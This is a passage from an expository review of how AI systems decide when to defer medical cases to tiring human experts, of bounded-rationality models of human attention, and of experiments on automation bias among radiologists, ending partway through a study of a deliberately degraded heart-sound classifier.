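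[w(ρ) − w(ρ + 1)] + … + [w(ρ + D − 1) − w(ρ + D)] = w(ρ) − w(ρ + D)

The immediate gain from deferral is w(ρ) − a, where a is the AI system's chance of being right on the current case. Deferral is therefore worthwhile only if w(ρ + D), the person's accuracy at the end of the planned workload rather than now, is greater than a.

On the example curve, a person who has decided 20 cases is 92% accurate on the current one. The AI system's confidence in its answer is 85%, so deferring gains 7 percentage points on this case. But the person will get 25 more cases, and deferring lowers their accuracy by a total of about 15 points across those cases, because the last of them now falls where accuracy is 77%. The AI system should therefore keep the case.

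In this model, the person's expected number of correct answers depends only on how many cases they get, not on which cases or when. The best plan for a known session is therefore to give the person the cases on which the AI system is least reliable, and to stop adding cases when the person's accuracy on the last one would drop to the AI system's accuracy on it. A fixed threshold on the AI system's confidence can achieve that. FALCON's problem is harder because it must assign each case as it arrives, without information about which cases will follow or how fast this particular person tires.

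### The constrained decision process

FALCON treats the session as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices whose consequences build up. The model specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, how an action changes the state, and the reward. In FALCON, the state is the current image plus the counter ρ, the actions are "AI" and "human", and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A constrained Markov decision process also limits the expected total of a second quantity. FALCON counts 1 for each deferral and 0 otherwise, so the limit applies to the person's expected workload.

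Zhang and colleagues set a lower limit d_l and an upper limit d_u on that workload. To get a coverage of about 40%, they require the AI system to defer between 55% and 65% of the cases. Training then maximises

expected correct answers − λ_u × max(0, J − d_u) − λ_l × max(0, d_l − J)

where J is the expected workload. The multipliers λ_u and λ_l act as prices for breaking the limits, and training adjusts them as it goes:

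λ_u ← max(0, λ_u + α(J − d_u))

λ_l ← max(0, λ_l + α(d_l − J))

The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. If the system defers 75% of cases when the upper limit is 65%, λ_u rises at every update until the penalty outweighs the extra correct answers from deferring. Once the workload drops below the limit, λ_u falls again, to zero if necessary. The lower limit works the same way and can force the system to defer cases that it would answer better itself. A clinic could accept this loss of accuracy to preserve a radiologist's skill.

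The limits apply to the average session, not to each one. A system could meet a target of 60 cases by deferring 40 on one day and 80 on the next. On the example curve, the person would give about three fewer correct answers over the two days than if the system deferred 60 on each day. A hospital that cares about the worst day still needs a daily cap.

FALCON trains on simulated people whose accuracy curves vary at random within set ranges. For one set of photographs, the starting accuracy lies between 70% and 90%, the floor between 40% and 50%, and the inflection between a quarter and half of the way through the session. This variation is meant to let the system work with a new person without first measuring how that person tires.

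### How much FALCON gains

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other deferral methods on four sets of images. Their main measure was the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is roughly the accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best other method scored 71.0. On microscope images of colon tissue, the scores were 84.1 and 83.2. FALCON's lead on CIFAR-100 was about 4 points when the simulated people tired rapidly. When they barely tired, dividing the cases was no better than having either the person or the AI decide them all.

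These gains may not come from tracking fatigue. The simulated person's accuracy depends only on the counter, so at a given coverage every method should get about the same number of correct answers from the person. If the test applies the curve to all methods alike, FALCON's lead must come mainly from choosing better which cases the AI system keeps, though more even workloads may help a little. FALCON's training directly rewards correct final answers, which may be why it chooses better.

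All the human answers in these tests are simulated. For a more realistic check, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the expert classifying the colon images was still simulated, with accuracy that followed the radiologists' curve.

The best way to divide cases also depends on the type of error. FALCON assumes that a tired person picks a wrong answer at random, so in cancer screening it would predict more misses and more false alarms. In the Norwegian records described earlier, false alarms fell as radiologists worked through a batch, because they became more reluctant to flag anything. A clinic that applied FALCON's model to these radiologists would take cases away from them when it might do better to correct for their higher threshold.

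### Learning from past answers

Mou and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the curve. Their method, EDA-L2D, short for Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer, replaces the fixed probability in the standard rule with one that depends on time:

P_t(person is right | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

They estimate the left-hand side in two ways. The simpler method learns a separate deferral score for each position in the session, such as the 30th image. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current image and whether the person's last checked answer was right. After deployment, the system can check the person only on cases it defers, so between deferrals it keeps using the last result.

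Taking time into account when dividing cases helps only if the person's accuracy crosses the AI system's. A radiologist whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% is still the better choice for every case where the AI system is 80% accurate. Mou and colleagues call a change in who is more accurate a "temporal crossing" and chose their test experts so that such crossings would occur.

For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, Mou and colleagues used records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 images in order. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second half for only 18 workers (0.7%). The researchers simulated experts whose accuracy over time matched that of three of those 18. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then declined sharply. Annotator 1004 had a short lapse and recovered, and annotator 54 declined more gradually. The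 table shows the accuracy of the person and the AI system together, using the recurrent version.

| Annotator | Standard rule | EDA-L2D | EDA-L2D without feedback | Gain with real answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 3.8 |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% | 1.8 |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0.8 |

The gains over the standard rule range from 0.9 to 3.3 points. For the last column, Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers instead of simulating them. This is a better test, because real people find some images harder than others. The gains are similar, though the one for annotator 54 is too small to distinguish from zero with 200 answers.

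However, the replay uses the same 200 answers from which Mou and colleagues calculated each annotator's curve, so the system already had a rough estimate of when annotator 1004 would lapse. Nobody knows whether that person would lapse at the same point in another session. This also explains why feedback on the person's answers added so little, at most 0.36 points, since accuracy that follows the expected course can mostly be predicted from the position in the session.

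Feedback matters more when an expert's accuracy changes unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated experts' accuracy by 15 points for five images. During the drop, feedback added 0.2 to 0.6 points, but the total gain over the standard rule shrank to 2.4 points for annotator 454, 0.7 for annotator 1004 and 0.15 for annotator 54. In another test, they extended the session by ten images beyond those seen in training, and when annotator 54 was 10 points less accurate than expected, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the standard rule.

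The feedback also has to arrive promptly. Delivering it only every ten images reduced its contribution for annotator 454 from 0.36 to 0.15 points, a bigger drop than randomly reversing 30% of the results caused. In cancer screening, it can take years to learn whether a woman whom the radiologist cleared had cancer. A clinic could get faster feedback by mixing in old scans with known diagnoses, but this would add to the radiologist's work.

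### The chest X-ray result

The largest medical test used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. EDA-L2D raised the average AUROC, a measure of diagnostic performance, from 0.792 to 0.836, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a second curve, from residents in an emergency department, the average rose from 0.774 to 0.806.

The expert was again simulated. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of accuracy over the week from the similarity scores of residents' draft reports described earlier. They rescaled it to between 69.5% and 88.5%, a range based on the accuracy of individual radiologists. They found that fatigue effects of this size were too small to change the deferral decisions over the week.

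They therefore exaggerated the variation for the main result, doubling the differences between weekdays and multiplying the swings within each day by six, so that the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of real performance. The increase from 0.792 to 0.836 shows that the method can follow a radiologist whose accuracy varies this widely. For radiologists who tire only as much as those in the original study seem to, the better-supported estimate of the benefit is close to zero.

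Neither group compared its method with the other's, but Mou and colleagues simulated people with a warm-up and fatigue curve like FALCON's in a test on abusive social media posts. EDA-L2D was 1.3 points more accurate than the standard rule with these simulated people. It also gained 0.9 points with people who improved through practice. FALCON's curve could not represent that steady improvement, because it only allows a person's accuracy to fall after the warm-up.

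### Hard cases and unnoticed recovery

Both methods simplify case difficulty. FALCON adds one to its counter whether the case took ten seconds or ten minutes, and its simulated person is equally accurate on easy and hard images. But a good division of cases sends people the hard ones, where they will probably make more errors than on an average case and may tire faster. A system that learns from past answers could then mistake a run of difficult scans for fatigue. EDA-L2D's network receives the image, so in principle it could adjust for difficulty, but it can't learn to do so in training because the simulated person's errors don't depend on the image.

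FALCON also leaves out recovery during a session, because the counter never goes down until it returns to zero overnight. In the model, a person who answers 42 cases without a pause is therefore as tired as one who takes an hour's lunch partway through. This contradicts the English screening data, in which experts' recall rates rose again after breaks. It also rules out a useful option, which is for the AI system to take over while the person rests and then resume deferring.

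EDA-L2D can represent recovery, but it may fail to detect it. Suppose the system estimates at 11 am that a radiologist is tired and stops deferring cases to them. It then receives no more of the radiologist's answers, so unless its training data included recovery around midday, it has no basis for deferring again in the afternoon.

Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather information. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. Their system usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability it picks at random among all available actions. They prove that its average disadvantage compared with the best fixed rule of the same type shrinks towards zero as it handles more cases. Under their general guarantee, though, making the bound on that disadvantage ten times smaller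 takes about 1,000 times as many cases.

The random actions also include the AI system's own possible answers, which is a practical problem. On a question with ten possible answers and one expert, only one random choice in eleven would consult the expert, and the others would give an answer at random. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for diagnosing patients. A hospital would have to restrict the random choices to deferrals, which take time but still have a radiologist judge the case.

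Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, avoid random choices. Their model gives every expert a hidden state that keeps changing according to learned rules, even when the system is not consulting that expert. If those rules included recovery, the system would predict that a radiologist had recovered after a long enough break and start deferring to them again. Consulting one expert also updates the estimates for others, to the extent that the experts usually change together. If the correlation between two experts is 0.5, observing one reduces the variance of the estimate for the other by 25%.

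So far, Montreuil and colleagues have tested this on forecasts, not on tired people. Two radiologists on the same night shift may well tire together, but one who slept badly would tire differently from the other. Planning becomes even harder when the person's values and biases are hidden along with their fatigue.

### Records of a person's errors

FALCON needs only a count of the cases a person has decided, which most workplaces already have. EDA-L2D needs a log of when each person was right and wrong, and an employer could use the same log to rank or dismiss staff. Mou and colleagues warn of this and recommend using such logs only for the deferral decision. A radiologist who fears the log might ask colleagues for help on difficult cases or spend longer on them, which would make the log less informative about fatigue.

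Feedback adds little, so the log of each person's errors is easier to give up. If people tire in a predictable way, a clinic could train the system on pooled past data and then run it without tracking anyone's errors, which lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a point in the CIFAR-10 tests. But the system would not react when someone has an unusually bad day. Mou and colleagues also want experts to be able to override the system, because if it wrongly rates a radiologist as tired, it will take over more cases, and its own errors on those cases may go unnoticed.

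## Limited attention and computation

Even a fully rested radiologist cannot study every part of every image. FALCON and EDA-L2D track changes in a person's accuracy, but they don't explain why the person examines one scan closely and glances at the next. Formal theories of bounded rationality explain this as a trade-off between the benefit of a better choice and the effort of finding it, so the limit on thinking becomes one term in an optimisation problem.

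### From a price on thinking to Boltzmann choice

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a default policy p₀. It gives the probability that the person would pick each option x without thinking about the case. Thinking changes the default into a new policy p. If U(x) is the utility of option x to the person, they choose p to maximise

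Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x) / p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the default and is zero if they are the same. Each unit of divergence lowers the objective by 1/β.

At the best p, the person can't gain by moving a little probability from one option to another. The marginal value of probability, U(x) − (1/β)(log[p(x) / p₀(x)] + 1), must therefore be equal for all options. Solving for p(x) gives

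p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the default treats all options alike, p₀ cancels out and what remains is Boltzmann choice, in which better options are chosen more often and β, the precision, sets how reliably. With very high precision the person nearly always picks the best option. With zero precision they follow the default.

If two options are worth 1 and 0 and are equally likely to be chosen by default, a person at precision 2 picks the better one with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88%. At precision 0.5, the probability is 62%.

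A person with precision 2 could always pick the better option, but it would not be worth the effort. Always being right would earn 1, minus 0.35 for the effort of thinking, which leaves 0.65. Being right 88% of the time earns 0.88, minus 0.16 for effort, which leaves 0.72. Guessing earns 0.5 and takes no effort.

If the utilities double to 2 and 0 and the precision halves from 2 to 1, the exponent is still 2, so the person still picks the better option 88% of the time. Only the product of precision and utility affects behaviour. A radiologist who cares a lot but thinks hastily therefore responds to alerts exactly like one who cares half as much and thinks twice as precisely.

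A default policy can also be mistaken for a preference. Suppose a radiologist clears 90% of scans by default and has precision 2. If recalling a particular woman is worth 1 unit more than clearing her, the formula gives a 45% chance of recall. A radiologist with no default, but with a dislike of recalls worth 1.1 units, would also have a 45% chance of recalling her. More time to think could distinguish the two. If it raised precision to 4, the radiologist with the default would recall 86% of such women, and the one with the dislike only 40%.

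### What Boltzmann choice leaves out

Ortega and Braun prove that the cost term must be logarithmic if the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on their probability, rises as they become less likely, and adds up over successive steps. In their account, a person with limited computing power looks at options at random until time runs out and takes the best one so far, and an outside observer uses the formula to describe the result. The person does not solve the problem that includes this cost, which would be harder than simply finding the best option.

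On this reading, precision corresponds to the number of options the person looks at, and each additional option helps less than the one before. In an example where a person draws numbers from 1 to 10, keeps the highest and loses 0.02 points per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws. The proof that random search matches the formula is weaker than it may seem, because its guarantee is tight only for a large number of draws, when both the searcher and the formula pick the best option almost every time anyway.

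A more serious problem is that in Boltzmann choice, the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available. Suppose a radiologist is equally likely to accept or reject an alert, and a developer adds a second "accept" button that does the same thing as the first. Boltzmann choice with an equal default then predicts that rejections will fall from a half to a third. The economist Gérard Debreu made this kind of criticism in 1960. Ortega and Braun respond that a new option can also change the default policy and the precision. This corrects the prediction only if something other than the observed choices determines the new default.

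### Choosing what to learn

Rational inattention supplies such a default. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that people's actions depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries a limited amount of information per second. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the idea to choices between separate options. The person starts with a belief about what each option is worth and can then ask any questions they like, at a price λ per unit of information. The amount of information is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

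H = −Σ P log P

where P is the probability of each possible state of the world. The cost is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would need to ask.

If the person chooses the best questions, the probability of picking option i when the options are really worth v₁, v₂ and so on is

P(i) = P₀(i) e^(vᵢ/λ) ÷ Σ P₀(j) e^(vⱼ/λ)

This is Ortega and Braun's rule with 1/λ as the precision, except that the default P₀(i) is now the share of all cases in which the person ends up picking option i. These shares follow from the person's initial beliefs and the effort it takes to get information. If the options look alike beforehand, the shares are equal and the rule reduces to ordinary Boltzmann choice. If a radiologist knows that two buttons both reject an alert, having the second button doesn't change how often they reject alerts.

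The theory also allows for not looking at all. Suppose again that a missed cancer is k times as bad as a needless recall, and let b now be the probability of cancer before the radiologist looks. It follows from Matějka and McKay's result that the radiologist should clear her without looking if

b e^(k/λ) + (1 − b) e^(−1/λ) ≤ 1

With k = 24 and an invented value of λ = 8, the left side is 0.998 for an ordinary screening examination with a 0.6% chance of cancer, so the radiologist does best not to look. If an alert raises the chance to 6%, the left side is 2.03 and the radiologist should look.

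No clinic would accept the first result, but a milder version of it changes how to interpret automation bias. In the German screening programme, radiologists spent about half as long on examinations that the software had tagged normal as on the others. A rationally inattentive radiologist would also look less carefully at tagged images and would sometimes miss a cancer, so a missed cancer under a "normal" tag is not enough to show bias. Showing bias would require evidence that radiologists look less carefully than is justified by the tag's reliability and the harm of missing a cancer.

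Sims's fixed capacity and Matějka and McKay's fixed penalty per unit of information have the same effect within a single choice problem, but not when the stakes change. If the stakes double in the earlier example, a person with a fixed penalty takes in more information, and their accuracy rises from 88% to 98%. A person with a fixed capacity is already using all of it, so their accuracy stays at 88%. A radiologist near the end of a shift may be closer to the person with a fixed capacity.

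### How people respond when more is at stake

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) found in laboratory experiments that people adjust their attention to incentives, but not as they would if each unit of entropy reduction took the same effort. Participants saw red and blue balls on a screen, and their pay depended on choosing the action that suited the proportion of red. They had no time limit, so anyone who found attention effortless could have counted the balls and always been right, but participants generally did not.

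If people just add random noise to fixed values, a new option can only take choices away from the old ones, but under rational inattention it can make an old option more popular. Suppose a person can count a set of red and blue balls before choosing between two options. Option A is safe, and option B is slightly better than A if most balls are red and slightly worse if most are blue. The difference is too small to make counting worthwhile, so the person picks A. Adding option C, which pays a lot if most balls are blue and loses a lot if most are red, makes counting worthwhile, and a person who finds mostly red balls will then pick B. One experiment tested this prediction, and according to the 2018 working version of the study, people did choose an existing option more often after another was added, broadly as the theory predicts.

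When people decide together with an AI system, adding an option to the screen can change how carefully they look at the options, as well as which one they pick.

When Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct answer, the behaviour of 81% of participants was consistent with some cost of information, though they acknowledge that this test was easy to pass. Participants typically became more accurate as the reward rose, but by less than they would have if every unit of information had the same cost, λ. Costs also differed widely between people, so an AI system could not safely use one person's λ to predict another's behaviour.

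In another experiment, Dean and Neligh changed how likely each state was beforehand. Participants mostly took this into account, unlike those in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with engineers and lawyers. The tasks differ in many ways (for example, Dean and Neligh's participants faced each problem repeatedly), so we can't tell from this contrast which result would apply to radiologists.

The entropy cost failed most clearly in predicting how well people distinguish similar states. It implies that people are equally accurate in all states with the same payoffs, but participants could tell 60 red balls from 50 much better than 51 from 50. A model of radiologists with a pure entropy cost would make the same mistake, treating an obvious tumour and a faint one as equally easy to detect if missing them did equal harm. The best-fitting models made similar states harder to distinguish and let attention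 respond less strongly to incentives, but they need more data to fit.

### Heuristics as the best use of limited computation

Rational inattention describes what information a person ends up with, but not the steps they take to get it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) address those steps in *Resource-rational analysis*. They point out that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so they narrow the candidates by assuming that the mind uses the one that works best given its limited resources. The idea comes from computer science, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program that the same machine could run would perform better. A real machine or person can reach this standard, unlike perfect rationality.

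When checking information takes effort, a heuristic can be the right choice even if it is less accurate. Suppose a radiologist can use a short rule that checks 2.4 features on average and is right 75% of the time, or a long rule that checks 7.7 and is right 77% of the time. If we subtract one percentage point of accuracy for the effort of checking each feature, the short rule scores 72.6 and the long one 69.3. If we subtract only 0.2 points per feature, the long rule scores higher, by 75.5 to 74.5. Gigerenzer and Brighton defend heuristics on different grounds. They found that a simple rule predicted new cases better than a complex one, so the simple rule would be the better choice even if thinking took no effort.

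Lieder and Griffiths complain that psychologists often use "bounded rationality" without specifying which limits they mean or how those limits lead to errors. Psychologists have also proposed so many heuristics that it is hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Resource-rational analysis should predict the choice from the task and the person's limits. If those limits change a lot, for instance through exhaustion, the researcher has to redo the analysis.

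### Is every behaviour optimal under some cost?

One objection is that a researcher can call almost anything optimal by choosing the right penalty for attention. If a radiologist ignores the left half of every image, the researcher can assume that looking left carries a very large penalty. This objection is largely correct for a single task, because the researcher can set the penalty to zero for whatever attention the person used and to infinity for every alternative. The only remaining requirement is that the person makes sensible use of the information they have.

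Choices in two tasks can contradict the theory. For example, a person might be right 90% of the time when a correct answer earns $1, but only 70% of the time when it earns $10. They would earn $7.90 on average from one question of each kind. Swapping the care they took over the two questions would raise this to $9.70 for the same total effort. No cost of information that is the same in both tasks can explain this behaviour. Dean and Neligh's 81% passed a test of this kind, which Caplin and Dean developed in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. They also show that even if people pass, there are limits to how precisely their choices can reveal the costs.

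It is more convincing to measure separately what people give up by thinking for longer. In online chess, a player who spends more time on one move has less for later ones, so a researcher can estimate both how much the extra time helps the current move and how much its loss harms later ones. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) does this with millions of moves. Highly skilled players balanced the two correctly, but weaker players spent too long on their moves. Players also allocated their time less well when they had less of it. If the same is true in clinics, the assumption that people use their attention optimally will be least accurate for novices and people under time pressure, who probably need the AI system's help most.

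People may also misjudge how much effort attention takes. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) varied the reward for accuracy and asked participants how much they would pay for an easier task. Participants were willing to pay more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood how much effort attention took them. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this. If the radiologists in the German programme make the same mistake, they will use the AI system too rarely on the examinations where help is most valuable.

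I think the objection succeeds against researchers who fit a penalty for attention or computation to one set of choices and then call those choices optimal. It is much weaker against a model that bases the penalty on measured time, or whose estimates from one task predict behaviour in another.

### Inferring how long a person searches

Boltzmann choice has a further limitation that matters when people plan several steps ahead. The probability of an action depends on how good the action is, but not on how hard that is to work out. Suppose a person prefers an orange star to a blue one, and walks to the orange star when both are easy to reach. In a second maze, the routes are just as long, but the one to the orange star is harder to work out, and the person goes to the blue star. Boltzmann choice predicts the same behaviour in both mazes, so an AI system that used it could wrongly conclude that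 the person's preferences had changed.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead model how long the person searches. An inference budget n is the number of steps of a search procedure that the person completes before acting. Because the AI system cannot observe n, it averages over the possible values:

P(a | s) = Σ P(n | person) × P(a | s, R, n)

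Here a is the action, s is the situation and R is the reward function, which gives a number for how much the person values each outcome. The system can estimate the budgets, and if it doesn't already know the person's values, it can estimate both together.

Running a separate search for every possible budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use procedures that can stop at any time and still give an answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through depths 1 to 19, so considering all 20 budgets takes about as long as considering the largest.

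They tried this on mazes, descriptions of colours and chess. The table shows how often each model made the right prediction.

| Task | No search | Comparison model | Inference budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | 5% | 20% (Boltzmann) | 44% |
| Colours, people grouped by skill | 83.3% | 83.9% (Boltzmann) | 84.0% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.3% | 83.5% (Boltzmann) | 82.7% |
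| Chess, people grouped by rating | 42.06% | 43.77% (another search setting) | 44.17% |

The large gain in the mazes comes from simulated agents, which searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead exactly as the budget model assumes. The budget model recovered their budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of precision did not differ significantly between the agents. This shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but it provides no evidence that people search this way.

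The colour task used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person described one of three colours so that another could pick it out. A literal speaker names the colour, while a more thoughtful one considers how the listener will interpret the words, and might call a purple shade "blue" if one of the other colours is a more typical purple. Each iteration of this reasoning uses one step of the budget.

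Jacob and colleagues inferred that the weakest pairs of players spoke only literally and that stronger pairs sometimes reasoned further. The inferred budgets are weak evidence about what the players were thinking. When they grouped players by skill, the budget model was only 0.1 points more accurate than Boltzmann choice. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it was 0.8 points less accurate than Boltzmann choice and did worse than a model with no such reasoning.

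In chess, Jacob and colleagues defined the budget as the number of positions a search program examined before choosing a move. They compared the budget model with one that varied how closely the search kept to typical human moves, not with Boltzmann choice. The budget model was 0.3 to 0.5 points more accurate, whether they grouped moves by the player's rating, the opponent's rating or the time allowed.

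The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and in games with more time per move. Since the clock measures thinking time independently, this is some evidence that the budgets reflect a real limit. But the comparison model's setting showed a similar, weaker trend.

So far, inference-budget models have not clearly outperformed Boltzmann models at predicting people, but they might still be better for deciding how to help. Suppose a radiologist tends to stop searching after finding one abnormality. A Boltzmann model would represent this as general unreliability, whereas a budget model could predict misses specifically on images with a second abnormality. The AI system could then show an alert only when the radiologist has found something and is about to move on.

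### Estimating limits from records

A system that ignores a person's limits can misread their values however much data it has. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, give the example of a ship's captain who likes port A best but can reach it only by a precise route through dangerous water. The captain, who is under strain and knows that mistakes are likely, sails instead to port B, where the route leaves more room for error. Standard methods for inferring a reward function assume that the captain chooses perfectly. Çelikok and colleagues prove that the captain's true preferences are then not among the reward functions these methods allow, because a perfect navigator with those preferences would have gone to A.

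Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, turn the problem around. An investigator specifies what the person ought to value, then estimates from records how the person's behaviour departs from that ideal. Their example has three parameters:

- **Flexibility** is how readily the person departs from a default policy to get a better result. It plays the same role as Ortega and Braun's precision.
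- **Optimism** is how far the person's working picture of the world departs from an unbiased one, for example by treating a test as more informative than it is.
- **Adaptivity** is how readily the person's beliefs change in response to surprising evidence.

They tested the method on simulated doctors who could order tests that were right 70% of the time. The doctors lost 1 point for each test, gained 10 for a correct diagnosis and lost 36 for a wrong one. Starting from even odds, an unbiased doctor diagnosed disease after three positive tests, when the probability was 93%. Two biased doctors diagnosed it after only two positive tests, when the probability was 84%. One of them had overreacted to the results, while the other had interpreted them correctly but had a lower threshold for stopping.

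Standard reward inference could not distinguish the two simulated doctors. It estimated that one considered a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and the other 2.6 times, with a margin of about 0.3 on each. The true figure was 3.6 for both, so both doctors seemed to care less about mistakes than they did. Jarrett and colleagues' method did distinguish them, which would be useful in practice because information about how reliable the tests are might help the doctor who overreacts but not the other. However, the method was given the correct values, and the doctors were simulated with the same kinds of bias that it was designed to detect.

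Jarrett and colleagues also applied it to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where the decision was whether to order an MRI scan. Estimated optimism was 0.26 for all patients, but 0.0017 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 0.0011 for women and 0.0004 for patients over 75. They interpret the lower estimates as greater caution towards patients at higher risk, in line with medical knowledge. But these three estimates are all practically zero, so their order means little.

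The estimates also depend on values that the researchers chose, such as a reward of 2.5 points for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition and a penalty of 1 point per scan. A doctor who cares more about certainty, or whose patients dislike scanners, could therefore look biased. The records come from a research study, whose schedule may explain some of the scans better than a doctor's judgement does.

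Jarrett and colleagues present their parameters as an "as-if" description of behaviour and make no claim about how clinicians actually think. A hospital could use such a description to find decisions worth reviewing. Before letting an AI system act on it, the hospital should check whether parameters estimated from a clinician's past decisions still predict their decisions when appointments become shorter or scans become cheaper.

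## Experiments on how people use AI advice

Clinical records rarely show what a doctor would have decided without the AI system's advice. Experimenters can find out by giving some people deliberately wrong advice and others none. In one experiment, the same doctors rejected good advice at the start of a session and followed bad advice at the end. Overall, the experiments don't suggest that people generally trust AI too much or too little.

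### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance usually means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both definitions assume that each case has a correct answer, as Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Let q be the share of advice that is right, u the share of right advice that a person rejects, and o the share of wrong advice that the person follows. The person then agrees with the advice at a rate of

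q(1 − u) + (1 − q)o

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and two radiologists use it.

| | Rejects right advice (u) | Follows wrong advice (o) | Agrees with the system | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 5% | 20% | 80% | 92% |
| Radiologist B | 20% | 80% | 80% | 68% |

A and B both follow 80% of the system's advice, but A is more accurate than the system alone and B is less accurate. B is equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, so B's choices contain no information about which advice to reject. A hospital that logged only the agreement rate could not distinguish A from B.

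A high rate of over-reliance can result from good decisions. If a nurse would be right 70% of the time alone, the system is right 90% of the time, and the nurse cannot spot its errors, the nurse does best to follow every suggestion. The over-reliance rate is then 100%. This is not automation bias, because the nurse has no evidence against the wrong suggestions.

People can also make the same mistake as the system without being influenced by it. To measure the effect of advice, an experiment must therefore compare people who got the advice with people who got none or got different advice.

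### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology lacks such a comparison. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong.

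The radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers were right only 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%, according to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. Five radiology societies cite the experiment in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, where they question the assumption that a person and an AI system will catch each other's errors.

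The fall is too large to dismiss, but it is larger than the harm that wrong advice does. Correct suggestions account for part of the 80%, so the radiologists would probably have scored lower than that without any advice. Suppose that inexperienced readers would be right 65% of the time alone (an invented figure). Right advice then raises their accuracy by about 15 points, and wrong advice lowers it by about 45. On those figures, the system improves accuracy overall as long as fewer than one suggestion in four is wrong.

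*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares how nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. The table shows how often they called a scan unremarkable when the AI system had wrongly marked something in it.

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
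|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so one unusual reader could change the result for a whole group. The table shows that the very experienced readers had some suspicion about 37% of these scans, both with and without the false mark. If they had been tested only with the mark, their suspicion could have been mistaken for automation bias.

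*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of residents reading breast images, counts any answer that matches the AI system's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This count includes errors the residents would have made anyway.

A changed answer is also weak evidence of bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they were about equally likely to say that the system had pointed out something they had missed or that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, they usually cited trust in the system. AI used as a safety net is meant to make people look again at findings they missed, whereas becoming more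 confident without looking again is closer to automation bias. A record of final ratings would not show that change in confidence.

### A heart-sound system that gets worse

Those experiments mixed right and wrong advice throughout. A reliable system can also break down without its users noticing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 48 people they describe as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

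Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its suggestions were 90% accurate in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

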